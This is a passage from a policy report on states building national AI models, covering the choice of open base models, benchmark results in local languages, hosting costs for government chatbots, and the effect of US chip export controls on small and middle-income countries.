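### Which models states build on

Meta's Llama is the most common base by a wide margin. CNAS finds it in 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose their base, including national models in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Greece and Chile. Google's Gemma family and models from the French company Mistral are tied for second. Three-fifths of the foreign bases are American.

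Almost no national projects used Chinese models before 2025, but by mid-2026 CNAS had counted Alibaba's Qwen in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM had direct technical help from another Chinese company, 01.AI, and reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base. Gordon reports that Saudi Arabia's Humain, a company backed by the state's investment fund, had the Chinese developer MiniMax build its newest Arabic model. Chavez calculated in Consensus Drift that if Qwen kept gaining one project every three months, Chinese models could be the base of about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027.

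The share of projects that train from scratch is less certain. CNAS wrote in August that from-scratch models make up about 40 percent of model projects, a new high, but its index lists 21 among roughly 63, or a third. The 40 percent figure fits the January data better, when 21 of 50 projects trained from scratch, counting four that also adapted a foreign model. Either way, at least a third of these projects chose to train from scratch, which costs more than ten times as much as adapting an open model.

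A state should not choose a base model only by how well it already handles the national language. Before adaptation, Apertus, which was trained on far more non-English text, averaged 63.6 in Estonian against Llama's 54.0. Afterwards Llama led 69.5 to 68.0, and its lead grew to five points in the finished chat models. In a blind comparison, students also preferred the answers of the Llama-based chat model. A government that insists on a fully open base such as Apertus for legal or ethical reasons may therefore give up some quality.

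### What adaptation buys

The clearest gains are in languages that the big developers neglect. *Sunflower* (2025) reports that adapted models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the best translation accuracy then available for 24 of the 31 languages spoken in Uganda. In Thai, *Typhoon-S* found that ThaiLLM, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra Thai training, kept a clear lead over a highly multilingual model on tests of native Thai after both had the same instruction tuning.

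*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested the factual knowledge of eight models with 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, such as the country's fertility rate in 2023. It asked each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Two of the models, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama, are versions of Llama 3 adapted to African languages.

| Model | Parameters | Correct in English | Correct in the four Nigerian languages (average) |
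| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | undisclosed | 28% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | undisclosed | 28% | 24.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | undisclosed | 29% | 23.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | not listed | 15% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 18% | 9.2% |
| N-ATLaS (adapted) | 8 billion | 15% | 9.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 17% | 6.2% |
| AfroLlama-V1 (adapted) | 8 billion | 11% | 4.5% |

N-ATLaS did as well in Nigerian languages as an open model about 30 times its size, but it got only about a third as many answers right as the best closed model. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 Igbo examples, as many as for Hausa and Yorùbá, yet it answered only 6 percent of the Igbo questions correctly. Fluency and factual knowledge seem to come from different training.

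The test doesn't show how much adaptation contributed, because it leaves out the unadapted Llama 3. Its results also give little reason to buy the best closed model, since no model got more than 31 percent of the Nigerian questions right in any language. The three strongest models scored 66 to 79 percent on the same questions about Britain and the United States, so the Nigerian figures were probably rare in their training text. Since 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report, a government would do better to let any decent model retrieve the report than to train a model on the numbers.

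In more widely used languages, a state may get what it needs just by choosing carefully among general models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested models in 91 languages and found that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best overall, but another model beat it in 36 of them. A ministry could gain something by taking a few weeks to test several models in its own language before buying or downloading one.

The best-known case of a local model beating a larger foreign one comes from the Swiss canton of Ticino. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for translation. Tuning raised its score on the company's own benchmark from 90 to 94 percent. The untuned 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 92 percent and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4 percent. Llama Scout apparently had no tuning for the task, so the comparison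 mostly shows that tuning helps, and a tuned Llama might well have matched the result. When EPFL published its account, a trial with about 100 cantonal employees had not yet started.

The canton had other good reasons for its choice. Staff must remove personal details from sensitive documents by hand before using online translators such as DeepL, but not before using a model in the canton's own data centre. Officials also wanted training data they could defend as lawful and ethical, which they did not have with their previous French model. For one well-defined task on confidential text, a small tuned model is probably the best value for a state of any size.

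### How long the lead lasts

A general model has already caught up with a local one in Estonian. Llammas, an earlier Estonian adaptation, is based on Llama 2. In tests by Dorkin and colleagues, the base version of Llammas averaged 51.7, while the unadapted Llama 3.1 of about the same size, which Meta released a year after Llama 2, averaged 54.0. Llammas was still well ahead on everyday common sense but far behind on reading comprehension and on inflecting Estonian nouns. Despite its lower average, users seemed to prefer Llammas. On a public site where Estonians compare anonymous answers, it ranked 18th among the open models, while the unadapted Llama 3.1 of that size was not in the top 20.

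The new Estonian model shares first place on that site with four much larger open models, the biggest of which has a trillion parameters. This result is impressive but fragile, because the model had received only 110 votes, its four rivals all date from 2025, and the published ranking leaves out closed models. One of the four, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, had no special Estonian training. A ministry with the hardware to run a model three times the size of the Estonian one could have used Gemma 3 without adapting it and got answers of roughly the same quality.

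An adapted model in a language with a fair amount of web text, such as Estonian or Thai, therefore probably keeps its lead over general models for one to two years. For most Ugandan languages the lead should last longer, because general models have so little text to learn from. When general models catch up, the state can move its data, tests and software to a newer base model. A team of ten could do that for about $1.5 million a year at the salaries and chip prices above, and a state that can't pay for it should probably not start adapting a model. Singapore updates its models this way, and by September 2026 had reached *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). Lu and colleagues explain that version 4 went from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region said smaller models were easier to afford and run.

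### Will there be good open models to adapt in 2030?

Adapting open models depends on companies continuing to release them. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark matters most, since more than half of the projects with a known base use Llama. Chavez writes in Consensus Drift that Meta's own reviews placed the model's chemical and biological capabilities above its "high risk" threshold before safeguards. If that was the real reason, companies will withhold more models as capabilities improve, and the most capable ones will be the least likely to be released openly.

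Licences can also prevent a state from adapting an open model. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION from scratch partly because the first Llama's licence ruled out commercial use, according to Lu and colleagues. It switched to adapting other models once more permissive licences appeared. Adapted models generally keep the licence of their base model. The Estonian team had to release its Llama version under Meta's terms, while its Apertus version has the much freer Apache 2.0 licence.

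Governments may also restrict the supply of open models. Scale AI's *The Cost of Control* (August 2026) mentioned reports that Beijing was considering curbs on overseas access to China's best models, including open-weight ones. Scale AI sells AI services to governments and has an interest in warning them about dependence, but China did propose new export controls two months later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft rules exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and promise simplified licensing for open-source exports. Existing Qwen and DeepSeek models would therefore stay available, but a new release might need a licence, which would give Beijing a way to delay it.

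American policymakers debated in July 2026 whether to restrict Chinese open models, and Microsoft drew criticism that summer for considering DeepSeek as the model behind its Copilot assistant. A US restriction could stop American cloud companies from hosting these models, though it could not delete copies in Cairo or Kampala. It would therefore hurt a government that rents servers from one of those companies much more than a government that owns its machines.

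Some good open models will probably still appear in 2030. The suppliers are spread over the United States, China and France and compete with each other, so new releases would end only if all of them stopped. Publicly funded developers such as the Swiss team provide a fallback, since their models are open by design and can serve as a base, as they did in Estonia. Open models seem less likely to stay only six to seven months behind closed ones. If safety concerns or export rules hold back the strongest releases, a state that adapts a model in 2030 may have to start from one that is a year or two behind the frontier. Chatham House, a London think tank, still judges dependence on foreign open models to be significantly better for middle powers than dependence on closed ones.

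Keeping a copy of an open model is a cheap precaution. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a few ordinary disks can hold every base model a ministry is likely to want. The ministry should save both the base and chat versions, because continued pre-training works best on the base and the merging trick needs both. It should also save the tokenizer, the software that runs the model and the licence text in force on the day of the download. With those files, a state could keep adding new laws, vocabulary and text to a 2026 model for years, though the model would gradually fall behind newer ones. Each update would cost tens of thousands of dollars in chip time.

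## What does it cost to run a national model for its users?

A national chatbot with one million daily users would cost roughly $4 million a year to host on a small model, and $8 million to $23 million on one of the largest open models. A ministry can run the same large model for its own staff for about $1 million a year in chips. A commercial service would often answer the same questions for less, so the case for self-hosting usually depends on secrecy and control.

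Developers pay to train a model once, but its host pays to run it every year, and the cost rises with use. Running the small chatbot for a year costs about as much as the whole adaptation project estimated in the previous section.

### Memory and speed

The chips that run the model must hold all its parameters in memory, along with a working record of each open conversation. They must also generate answers fast enough to keep up with demand at the busiest time of day.

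chips for memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ memory per chip

chips for speed = tokens written per second at peak ÷ tokens per second per chip

The host needs enough chips to hold the model in memory or enough to serve its users at a reasonable speed, whichever number is larger. These numbers can differ widely for a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them per token, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the cloud company Hyperstack. Memory has to hold all 2.8 trillion, while speed depends mostly on the 104 billion. A model like this is expensive for a host with few users and much better value for a host with many.

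Chips can also write answers for many people at once, because they read the active parameters from memory only once per step for the whole group. Larger groups raise the total output but slow down each answer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of the model-serving program vLLM, describes this trade-off. In their test, 16 Nvidia GB300 chips wrote 118 tokens per second for a single user. Speed rose to 370 when a small helper model guessed several tokens ahead and the large model checked the guesses. These speeds don't measure how many people the chips could serve at once.

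### A ministry running a very large model

Suppose a ministry wants to run Kimi K3 on documents it can't send abroad. The model doesn't fit on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which has 8 × 192 gigabytes, or 1.54 terabytes, of memory. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters would need only 1.4 terabytes, but AMD (2026) puts the model's files at about 1.56 terabytes, probably because some parameters take more than half a byte. The ministry needs two B200 servers, the minimum that vLLM gives, or one server of the newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each.

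EconoTimes gave a price of $9.52 per B200-hour for late November. At that price, renting one eight-GPU server for a year costs about $0.67 million (9.52 × 8 × 8,760 hours). The table compares the possible set-ups, all rented for a full year.

| Chips | Price per chip-hour | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 B200s | $9.52 | $1.33 million |
| 8 B300s | $10.85 | $0.76 million |
| 32 H100s | $2.95 | $0.83 million |
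| 32 H100s at Hyperstack's spot price | $2.00 | $0.56 million |
| 64 B300s | $10.85 | $6.1 million |

A cloud company can usually take back spot-priced chips at short notice, so the fourth row suits testing better than daily government work. The last row is included because Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 chips for efficient serving, according to Kargwal's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. A ministry with a few thousand staff can use fewer chips and accept some inefficiency.

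The $9.52 hourly rate is probably too high for a year-long contract. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that short-term B200 rents rose 28 percent between May and November 2026, against 22 percent for one-year contracts and 14 percent for two-year ones, according to the price tracker Silicon Data. If all three prices had been equal in May, a one-year contract would now cost about $9.07 an hour and a two-year contract about $8.48. Contracts are usually cheaper than short rentals to begin with, so the real rates are probably lower still. At $5.45 an hour, the median advertised price for the newest group of chips, the cost of a B200 server would fall to $0.38 million a year. Prices also vary by supplier, and IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s advertised at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour.

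A long contract signed now could also turn out badly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), however, reports only a small one-off dip in on-demand prices and stable spot rents. It also cites an index on which the B200's rental price rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, which makes current prices a poor basis for a three-year budget.

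With 1,000 staff, the B300 server costs about $760 per person per year, or $63 a month. Most of that pays for memory, since 1,000 people would leave the chips idle nearly all the time. Smaller models avoid this problem. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a single older A100 chip, which costs $15,000 and generates 190 tokens per second, or about 120 million tokens a month over eight-hour working days. If each official receives 4,000 tokens of answers a day and the chip is busy 40 percent of the time, it can serve roughly 550 people. The server around the chip and the staff to run it would cost far more than the chip.

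Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing, advises most teams to buy access to the largest models through an API and host smaller ones for high-volume work. That is sound advice for ordinary business, but a ministry may need a large model most for the confidential documents it can't send out. It could host a small model for routine confidential work, use an API for everything public, and pay for its own large model only if tests show that the small one isn't good enough.

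### A chatbot for one million people

Suppose a national model has one million daily users who each ask ten questions a day. For each question, the model reads 1,600 tokens of instructions, earlier conversation and documents, then writes a 400-token answer. That is 20,000 tokens per user per day, or 7.3 trillion tokens a year for the whole service. The model writes 4,000 of each user's daily tokens, which averages about 46,000 written tokens per second across all users. Usage falls at night because most people in a small country sleep at the same time, so assume that the average load is 40 percent of what the chips can handle. The host then needs enough chips to write about 116,000 tokens per second.

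The small model has about 30 billion parameters, like the adapted model in the previous section, and fits easily on one H100. The estimate assumes that each H100 generates 2,000 tokens per second across all its users, after accounting for time spent processing prompts. Meeting demand then takes 58 chips, or 64 in full servers. For the large model, Kimi K3, the estimate assumes 500 tokens per second per B200, so meeting demand takes 232 chips, or 240 in sets of 16.

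These speeds are the weakest assumptions here. An experienced team might get two or three times the speed from the same chips, while a beginner could do much worse. At the A100 speed in the hosting study, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 610 chips, which would cost $9 million to buy. That estimate uses an older chip and a larger model, and the study's speed probably reflects only a few simultaneous users.

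| Yearly cost | Small model (64 H100s) | Large model (240 B200s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips, power included | $1.5 million | $20.0 million |
| Buying chips, spread over four years | $0.7 million | $3.6 million |
| Repairs and spare parts for bought chips | $0.3 million | $1.4 million |
| Power and cooling for bought chips | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |
| Staff and security, either way | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
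| Total with rented chips | $4.0 million | $22.5 million |
| Total with bought chips | $3.6 million | $8.1 million |

The table uses rents of $2.74 an hour for an H100, the mid-October transaction price, and $9.52 for a B200. An installed H100 costs $42,900, as in the Brazil and Mexico study. For the B200, the table uses $60,000, based on a CFi.CN article reporting that cloud companies recover a chip's cost in about nine months. Nine months at $8.92 an hour comes to $59,000. Woodward and Rogoyski imply somewhat less, $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, for clusters of 100,000.

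The power figures are also based on Woodward and Rogoyski, who put the grid supply of such a cluster at 130 to 180 megawatts, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, which should include cooling. Poland's Helios machine drew only about 0.7 kilowatts per chip, according to CNAS, but its chips are a generation older. At 1.8 kilowatts each, 240 chips need 0.43 megawatts, which a city grid can usually supply without special permits. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up about 7 percent of the cost of running the large model on purchased chips, so cheap power is a weak reason to host a model domestically.

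The staff row is based on fifteen engineers at $110,000 a year, because someone has to be on call at night. The remaining $850,000 for security tests, audits and network links is a guess, and a service that holds citizens' private questions could easily need more. The table leaves out the people who build the app and handle complaints, because the state would need them with a commercial model too.

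The purchase row includes chip replacement, since the table writes the chips off after four years. At the 28 percent yearly loss in value that Cottier and colleagues use, a chip would still be worth about a quarter of its price by then. A host could run the chips for longer, but they would break down more often and use more power per token than newer ones.

For the large model, buying the chips becomes cheaper than renting them within about ten months. Renting makes more sense for training, which takes only a few months, but a chatbot runs all year. To buy, the state needs $14.4 million up front and must be able to obtain the chips, which may require an export licence. For the small model, the choice hardly matters because staff cost more than chips.

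Output length affects the cost even more than the choice between renting and buying. If a reasoning model writes 2,000 tokens of intermediate steps before each 400-token answer, it writes six times as much as it would for the answer alone. The large model would then need about 1,440 chips, costing roughly $120 million a year if rented or $36 million if bought. A ministry can limit this cost by using the reasoning mode only for hard questions.

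### When hosting is cheaper than buying tokens

An API customer pays per token, so the comparison with hosting depends on the price per million tokens, which differs by model and changes often. A ministry could follow a published measure such as Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a daily average across commercial providers. Each price in the table is an assumed average of the lower price for tokens read and the higher price for tokens written. The last two columns give the number of daily users above which hosting is cheaper.

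| Model | Assumed API price per million tokens | API bill for one million users | Break-even, rented chips | Break-even, bought chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | $0.20 | $1.5 million | never | 6.4 million |
| Small | $0.30 | $2.2 million | 3.8 million | 2.2 million |
| Small | $0.50 | $3.7 million | 1.2 million | 1.0 million |
| Large | $1 | $7.3 million | never | 1.5 million |
| Large | $2 | $14.6 million | never | 280,000 |
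| Large | $3 | $21.9 million | 1.3 million | 150,000 |

"Never" means that renting the chips alone costs more than the API bill, however many people use the service. Hosting a large model can save money for a state that owns its chips and has a popular service, but usually not for one that rents them. Cost alone rarely justifies hosting the small model.

Commercial providers have a lasting cost advantage because they serve customers in many time zones, which keeps their chips busier than a single country can. If the national service could keep its chips 80 percent busy instead of 40, it would need half as many. It could also use the idle hours at night for training. The 64 H100s in the small example would be free for about 336,000 GPU-hours a year, more than the 200,000 or so that an adaptation project takes.

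Price changes in 2026 have also favoured buying tokens over hosting a model. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, while chip rents rose. Companies can't charge less than their costs forever, so a government that plans around today's prices could face a large increase later. But a ministry loses little by waiting, since it can buy tokens now and start hosting if prices rise.

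Low use is the other danger. If a state built the small chatbot for a million daily users and got only 20,000, the number Egune had in Mongolia, it would pay $200 per user per year. Serving all 20,000 through an API at $0.30 per million tokens would cost about $44,000 a year. A government could start with one server and add more as use grows, but it would still need most of the staff.

By 2030, chip prices will matter much more for hosting than for training. Rent makes up nearly 90 percent of the bill for hosting the large model on rented chips. If the price of computing falls to about a fifth of its current level, as on the falling path described earlier, the $20 million in rent drops to about $4 million. If the price doubles, rent rises to $40 million. Usage is at least as uncertain as chip prices, because an agent working through a long task can easily use ten times as many tokens as a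 chat.

### What three governments' budgets would buy

The University of Cape Town's compute centre has a grant of ZAR 71 million ($4.2 million) and aims for about 100 users in the first year and 300 users at five or more institutions by the third, according to CNAS. The number of chips is undisclosed. The whole grant would buy 98 H100s at $42,900 each, but it must also cover storage and networking, so half that number is more likely. Solar panels with a peak output of about 180 kilowatts will supply part of the power. Averaged over day and night, they might produce around 36 kilowatts, enough for perhaps 20 to 30 chips.

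On these figures, the Cape Town hardware could be close to what the small chatbot needs. But the university is building it for researchers, who will train and adapt models as well as run them. The grant is also a one-off, while the chatbot's staff alone would cost $2.5 million a year. This is a common weakness of donor-funded computing, which often has a budget for equipment but not for the people who run it.

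Abu Dhabi is at the other extreme. The $3.54 billion budget of its sovereign cloud is enough to rent 4,000 B200 chips for more than ten years, even at $9.52 an hour each. Part of the money probably pays for moving government systems to the cloud, which the project has hired Deloitte to help with. By the estimates above, 4,000 chips could serve a large model to over 16 million daily users, several times the emirate's population. But the project aims to automate the government itself, which could use far more tokens per person than a chatbot does.

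South Korea's planned free chatbot is the best test of a service for the general public. About half of the country's 51 million people used generative AI in February, and nearly 23 million of them used ChatGPT, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). The $186 million that the science ministry has requested for hosting would rent enough chips to serve a model like Kimi K3 to about 9 million people a day, or cheaper models to many more. That is a plausible capacity for the plan if many people who try the chatbot use it only occasionally.

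The government also wants personalised agents from 2027 for tasks such as managing savings and planning retirement. If each user's agent needed ten times as many tokens, the same money would cover fewer than 1 million people on the large model. The government would have to ration the agents, use smaller models or spend far more. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said that to win people over from foreign services they already pay for, "we need to provide services that are even better". A government can't do that cheaply, because foreign companies keep paying to improve their services.

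### Hosting sensitive government work

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for sensitive government and critical-infrastructure work costs "tens to low hundreds" of millions of dollars. They describe this as an order-of-magnitude figure and give no calculation or time period, but a rough calculation is possible.

Suppose 200,000 officials and operators of power, water and health systems use a large model as heavily as the chatbot's users. They work mostly in office hours, so the chips are busy only 20 percent of the time. One site then needs 96 B200 chips, and the state builds a second identical site in case the first fails. The 192 chips cost $11.5 million. Repairs, power, 30 staff and $1 million for security add about $5.9 million a year. Over four years the total is about $35 million, not counting the buildings.

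If agents raise the number of tokens tenfold, the two sites need about 1,860 chips and the four-year total rises to about $190 million. Woodward and Rogoyski's range is therefore a good estimate of what a national programme costs over several years, with heavy use of agents at the upper end, but it is much too high as an entry price. A ministry that wants one large model for confidential documents can start for about $1 million a year in rented chips, and a small model costs less. Since most of the money goes on chips, a government spending at the upper end has reason to ask whether every task needs the large model.

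A state can also pay a cloud company for a "sovereign" version of its service, an option between hosting and an API. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, an American cloud company runs the service and adds controls, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. In the other, a local company operates the cloud. The paper finds these arrangements "more costly and complicated to operate" than ordinary ones. It also notes that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that American law still reaches them.

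Nvidia sells ready-made data centres, often through national telephone companies, and some can be running within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Nvidia has led or supported such projects in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. This may be the most practical route for a small state, because the telephone company already has buildings, power and staff on call at night. The state would still depend on Nvidia for replacement chips about every four years.

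## How do export controls limit what these states can buy and use?

Most small and middle-income states can buy the chips for a national model without an American export licence, which is government permission to sell a controlled product abroad. A ministry in Ghana, Nepal or Mexico, for example, does not need one for the hundreds or few thousand chips involved. Since November 19, 2026, however, buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence even for a small order, unless the buyer is an American company. Mongolia, Pakistan and several other countries need one because they are on older lists.

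Export controls are more likely to delay these countries by months and reduce their independence somewhat than to block them outright. Access to the best American models is less secure than access to chips, because the US government cut off all foreigners from those models overnight in June 2026.

### Three groups of countries

American controls on AI chips began in October 2022 with China as the main target. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended them to the whole world with the AI diffusion rule. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the rule's three groups. Eighteen close allies kept easy access, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, stayed almost completely cut off. The remaining countries, more than 120, could each import computing power equal to about 50,000 advanced chips, the limit that the Brazil and Mexico study used.

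The middle group included rich countries, such as Switzerland, Singapore and Portugal, as well as poor ones. A machine the size of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has 10,752 chips, would have used about a fifth of the cap. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the first American export control on AI models themselves.

The most useful part of the rule for a national model was an exception for small orders. It let a buyer import roughly 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence, and these did not count against the cap. The middle-case training run described earlier needs about 1,560 of these chips.

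The rule never applied. Exporters were due to start complying with most of it on May 15, 2025, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That same month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and allies in the middle group had protested. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026.

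Meanwhile, an older rule stayed in force. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this on May 31. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance came amid concern that Chinese AI companies were getting chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned exporters that they could not rely on the buyer's location alone. A government that hires a Chinese company to build and own its AI servers therefore can't count on getting Nvidia chips for them.

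### The draft that sorted buyers by order size

In early March 2026, Bloomberg and other outlets reported on a draft BIS rule that would have replaced the country groups with tiers based on order size and applied worldwide, even to allies. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) collects the details from press reports.

The lowest tier covered orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 is roughly twice as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so the tier's limit was equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, again enough for a typical national model. Fudan's analysts, who are critical of US policy, expected even these orders to carry conditions, including proof that the customer was in business before October 2022, which is meant to catch shell companies. A state company set up specially to build a national model would fail that test.

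A buyer of more than 1,000 chips would have needed the US government's approval before applying for a licence. Fudan's analysts thought the buyer would have to disclose the data centre's purpose and tenants, and might have to admit American inspectors. Above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. No small or middle-income state outside the Gulf plans anything near that size.

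After the draft became public, Nvidia and AMD shares fell by about 2 percent, and a White House official told the news site Axios that the draft did not reflect the Trump administration's direction. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought it could help keep chips from reaching the wrong hands but called its licence requirements "overly broad". He suspected that the administration was more interested in gaining leverage over allies than in security. The administration withdrew the draft on March 13, about a week after it became public.

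Three days later, the Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups and propose complete AI packages for export, with chips, storage, models, security and applications from one seller. This American AI Exports Program could suit a small state with few engineers, because a single seller would handle most of the paperwork. But the state would then depend on that group for every layer, and most sovereign AI programmes aim to avoid such dependence.

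### The rule in force since November 19

The current rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on the day of publication as an "interim final rule", without the usual consultation beforehand. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so some details may change.

The BIS interim final rule replaces the worldwide licence requirement left over from 2025 with shorter country lists. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), and adds five more countries.

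| Where the buyer is | Licence for advanced American chips | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the world | No, unless the buyer or its parent company is from China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Switzerland, Estonia, Uruguay, Ghana, Nepal, Mexico |
| The five added countries | Yes, except for companies with headquarters in the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
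| Groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Mongolia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Egypt |
| Group D:5 | Yes, and large-scale renting abroad may need one too | Libya, Sudan |

All five added countries are small or middle-income and have AI projects like those described above. Singapore has SEA-LION, Indonesia has Sahabat-AI and Thailand has ThaiLLM. Brazil announced a $320 million supercomputer upgrade in 2024, and any chips it still has to buy for that machine now need a licence. The Brazil and Mexico study treated the two countries as facing the same American limits, but they no longer do.

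The rule also covers transfers within a country, so a university in São Paulo can't pass its H100s on to a ministry without permission. The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

There no longer seems to be an exception for small orders. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists the 2025 exception among the provisions that BIS deleted. His investment newsletter recommends Nvidia's shares, so it is not a neutral source on the rule's merits, but its list of deletions is consistent with Morrison Foerster's summary. A Thai hospital that wants one server with eight H100s would therefore have to apply for a licence. The 2025 rule was much more restrictive on paper, but it would have let the hospital buy the server without one.

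The rule gives a 90-day grace period, which runs to February 17, 2027, to data centres that already supply a lot of computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries. A buyer in Jakarta waiting for an order does not get this period, and the only relief is a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already on their way. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), by contrast, reports that companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to obtain licences.

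### The American reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly concerned about diversion, in which chips sold to one country end up serving users in another. The rule describes the risk in the five countries as "unacceptable". Its other main part deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries instead of importing them. BIS argues that this computing power could help train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI.

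The worry that exported chips will end up in China has some basis. Johnson cites reports that an executive of Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington for its links to China, helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At about $60,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy around 200,000 chips, more than 100 times what a typical national model needs. A ministry's cluster would be very small by comparison, even if all of it were diverted, and the model it trains would be no better than ones that anyone can already download.

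This is a good argument for exempting small orders. The best reply is that smugglers can split a large order among many small buyers, which is why BIS asks so many questions about who really owns a customer. A workable exemption would probably have to cover only governments and public universities, which are harder to fake than companies.

BIS also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the control system for countries that tolerate evasion. A small state with a large data-centre industry could therefore lose easy access to chips because of what a private company did on its territory.

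### What a licence costs a national model

National models need few chips compared with the amounts American officials have tried to limit. The table converts the chip needs estimated earlier into H100s and compares them with the 2025 cap and the amounts in the leaked draft.

| What the state wants to do | H100s or equivalent | Share of the 50,000 cap | Treatment in the leaked draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
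| Run Kimi K3 for one ministry | about 36 | 0.1% | Lowest tier |
| Adapt an open model, or host a small chatbot for a million people | 64 | 0.1% | Lowest tier |
| Host a large chatbot for a million people | about 550 | 1% | Lowest tier |
| Train a model of DeepSeek V3's size in 90 days | 1,560 | 3% | Lowest tier |
| Repeat the Apertus run in 90 days | 4,096 | 8% | Prior approval |

Even the strictest of these schemes allowed each country enough chips for several national models, so the caps were never the real obstacle. A state would run out of money long before it reached 50,000 chips. The November rule has no cap, and access under it depends on whether and when BIS grants approval.

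The rule is about two weeks old, so there is no record of approvals yet. Refusing a public university in Brazil would be hard to justify, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has been willing since January 2026 to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. Refusal seems most likely for projects with Chinese partners, so Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, which had help from the Chinese company 01.AI, might have trouble.

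Winning US approval to buy advanced chips can involve concessions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, about six months after President Trump announced an AI partnership with the UAE. According to Fudan's analysts, the UAE removed equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Poorer states can pay to replace their Huawei equipment, but they can't offer such investments. But they also want far fewer chips, so officials may demand less from them.

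A six-month wait for chips would be expensive but bearable. The middle-case team of 70 people costs $7.7 million a year, so the wait would waste up to $3.9 million in salaries, about 7 percent of the $55 million budget. The team could use the time to prepare data and run small tests on rented chips, but the model would still come out six months later and be that much further behind. The forms and legal advice probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, which hardly matters for a big project but could deter a university that wants one server.

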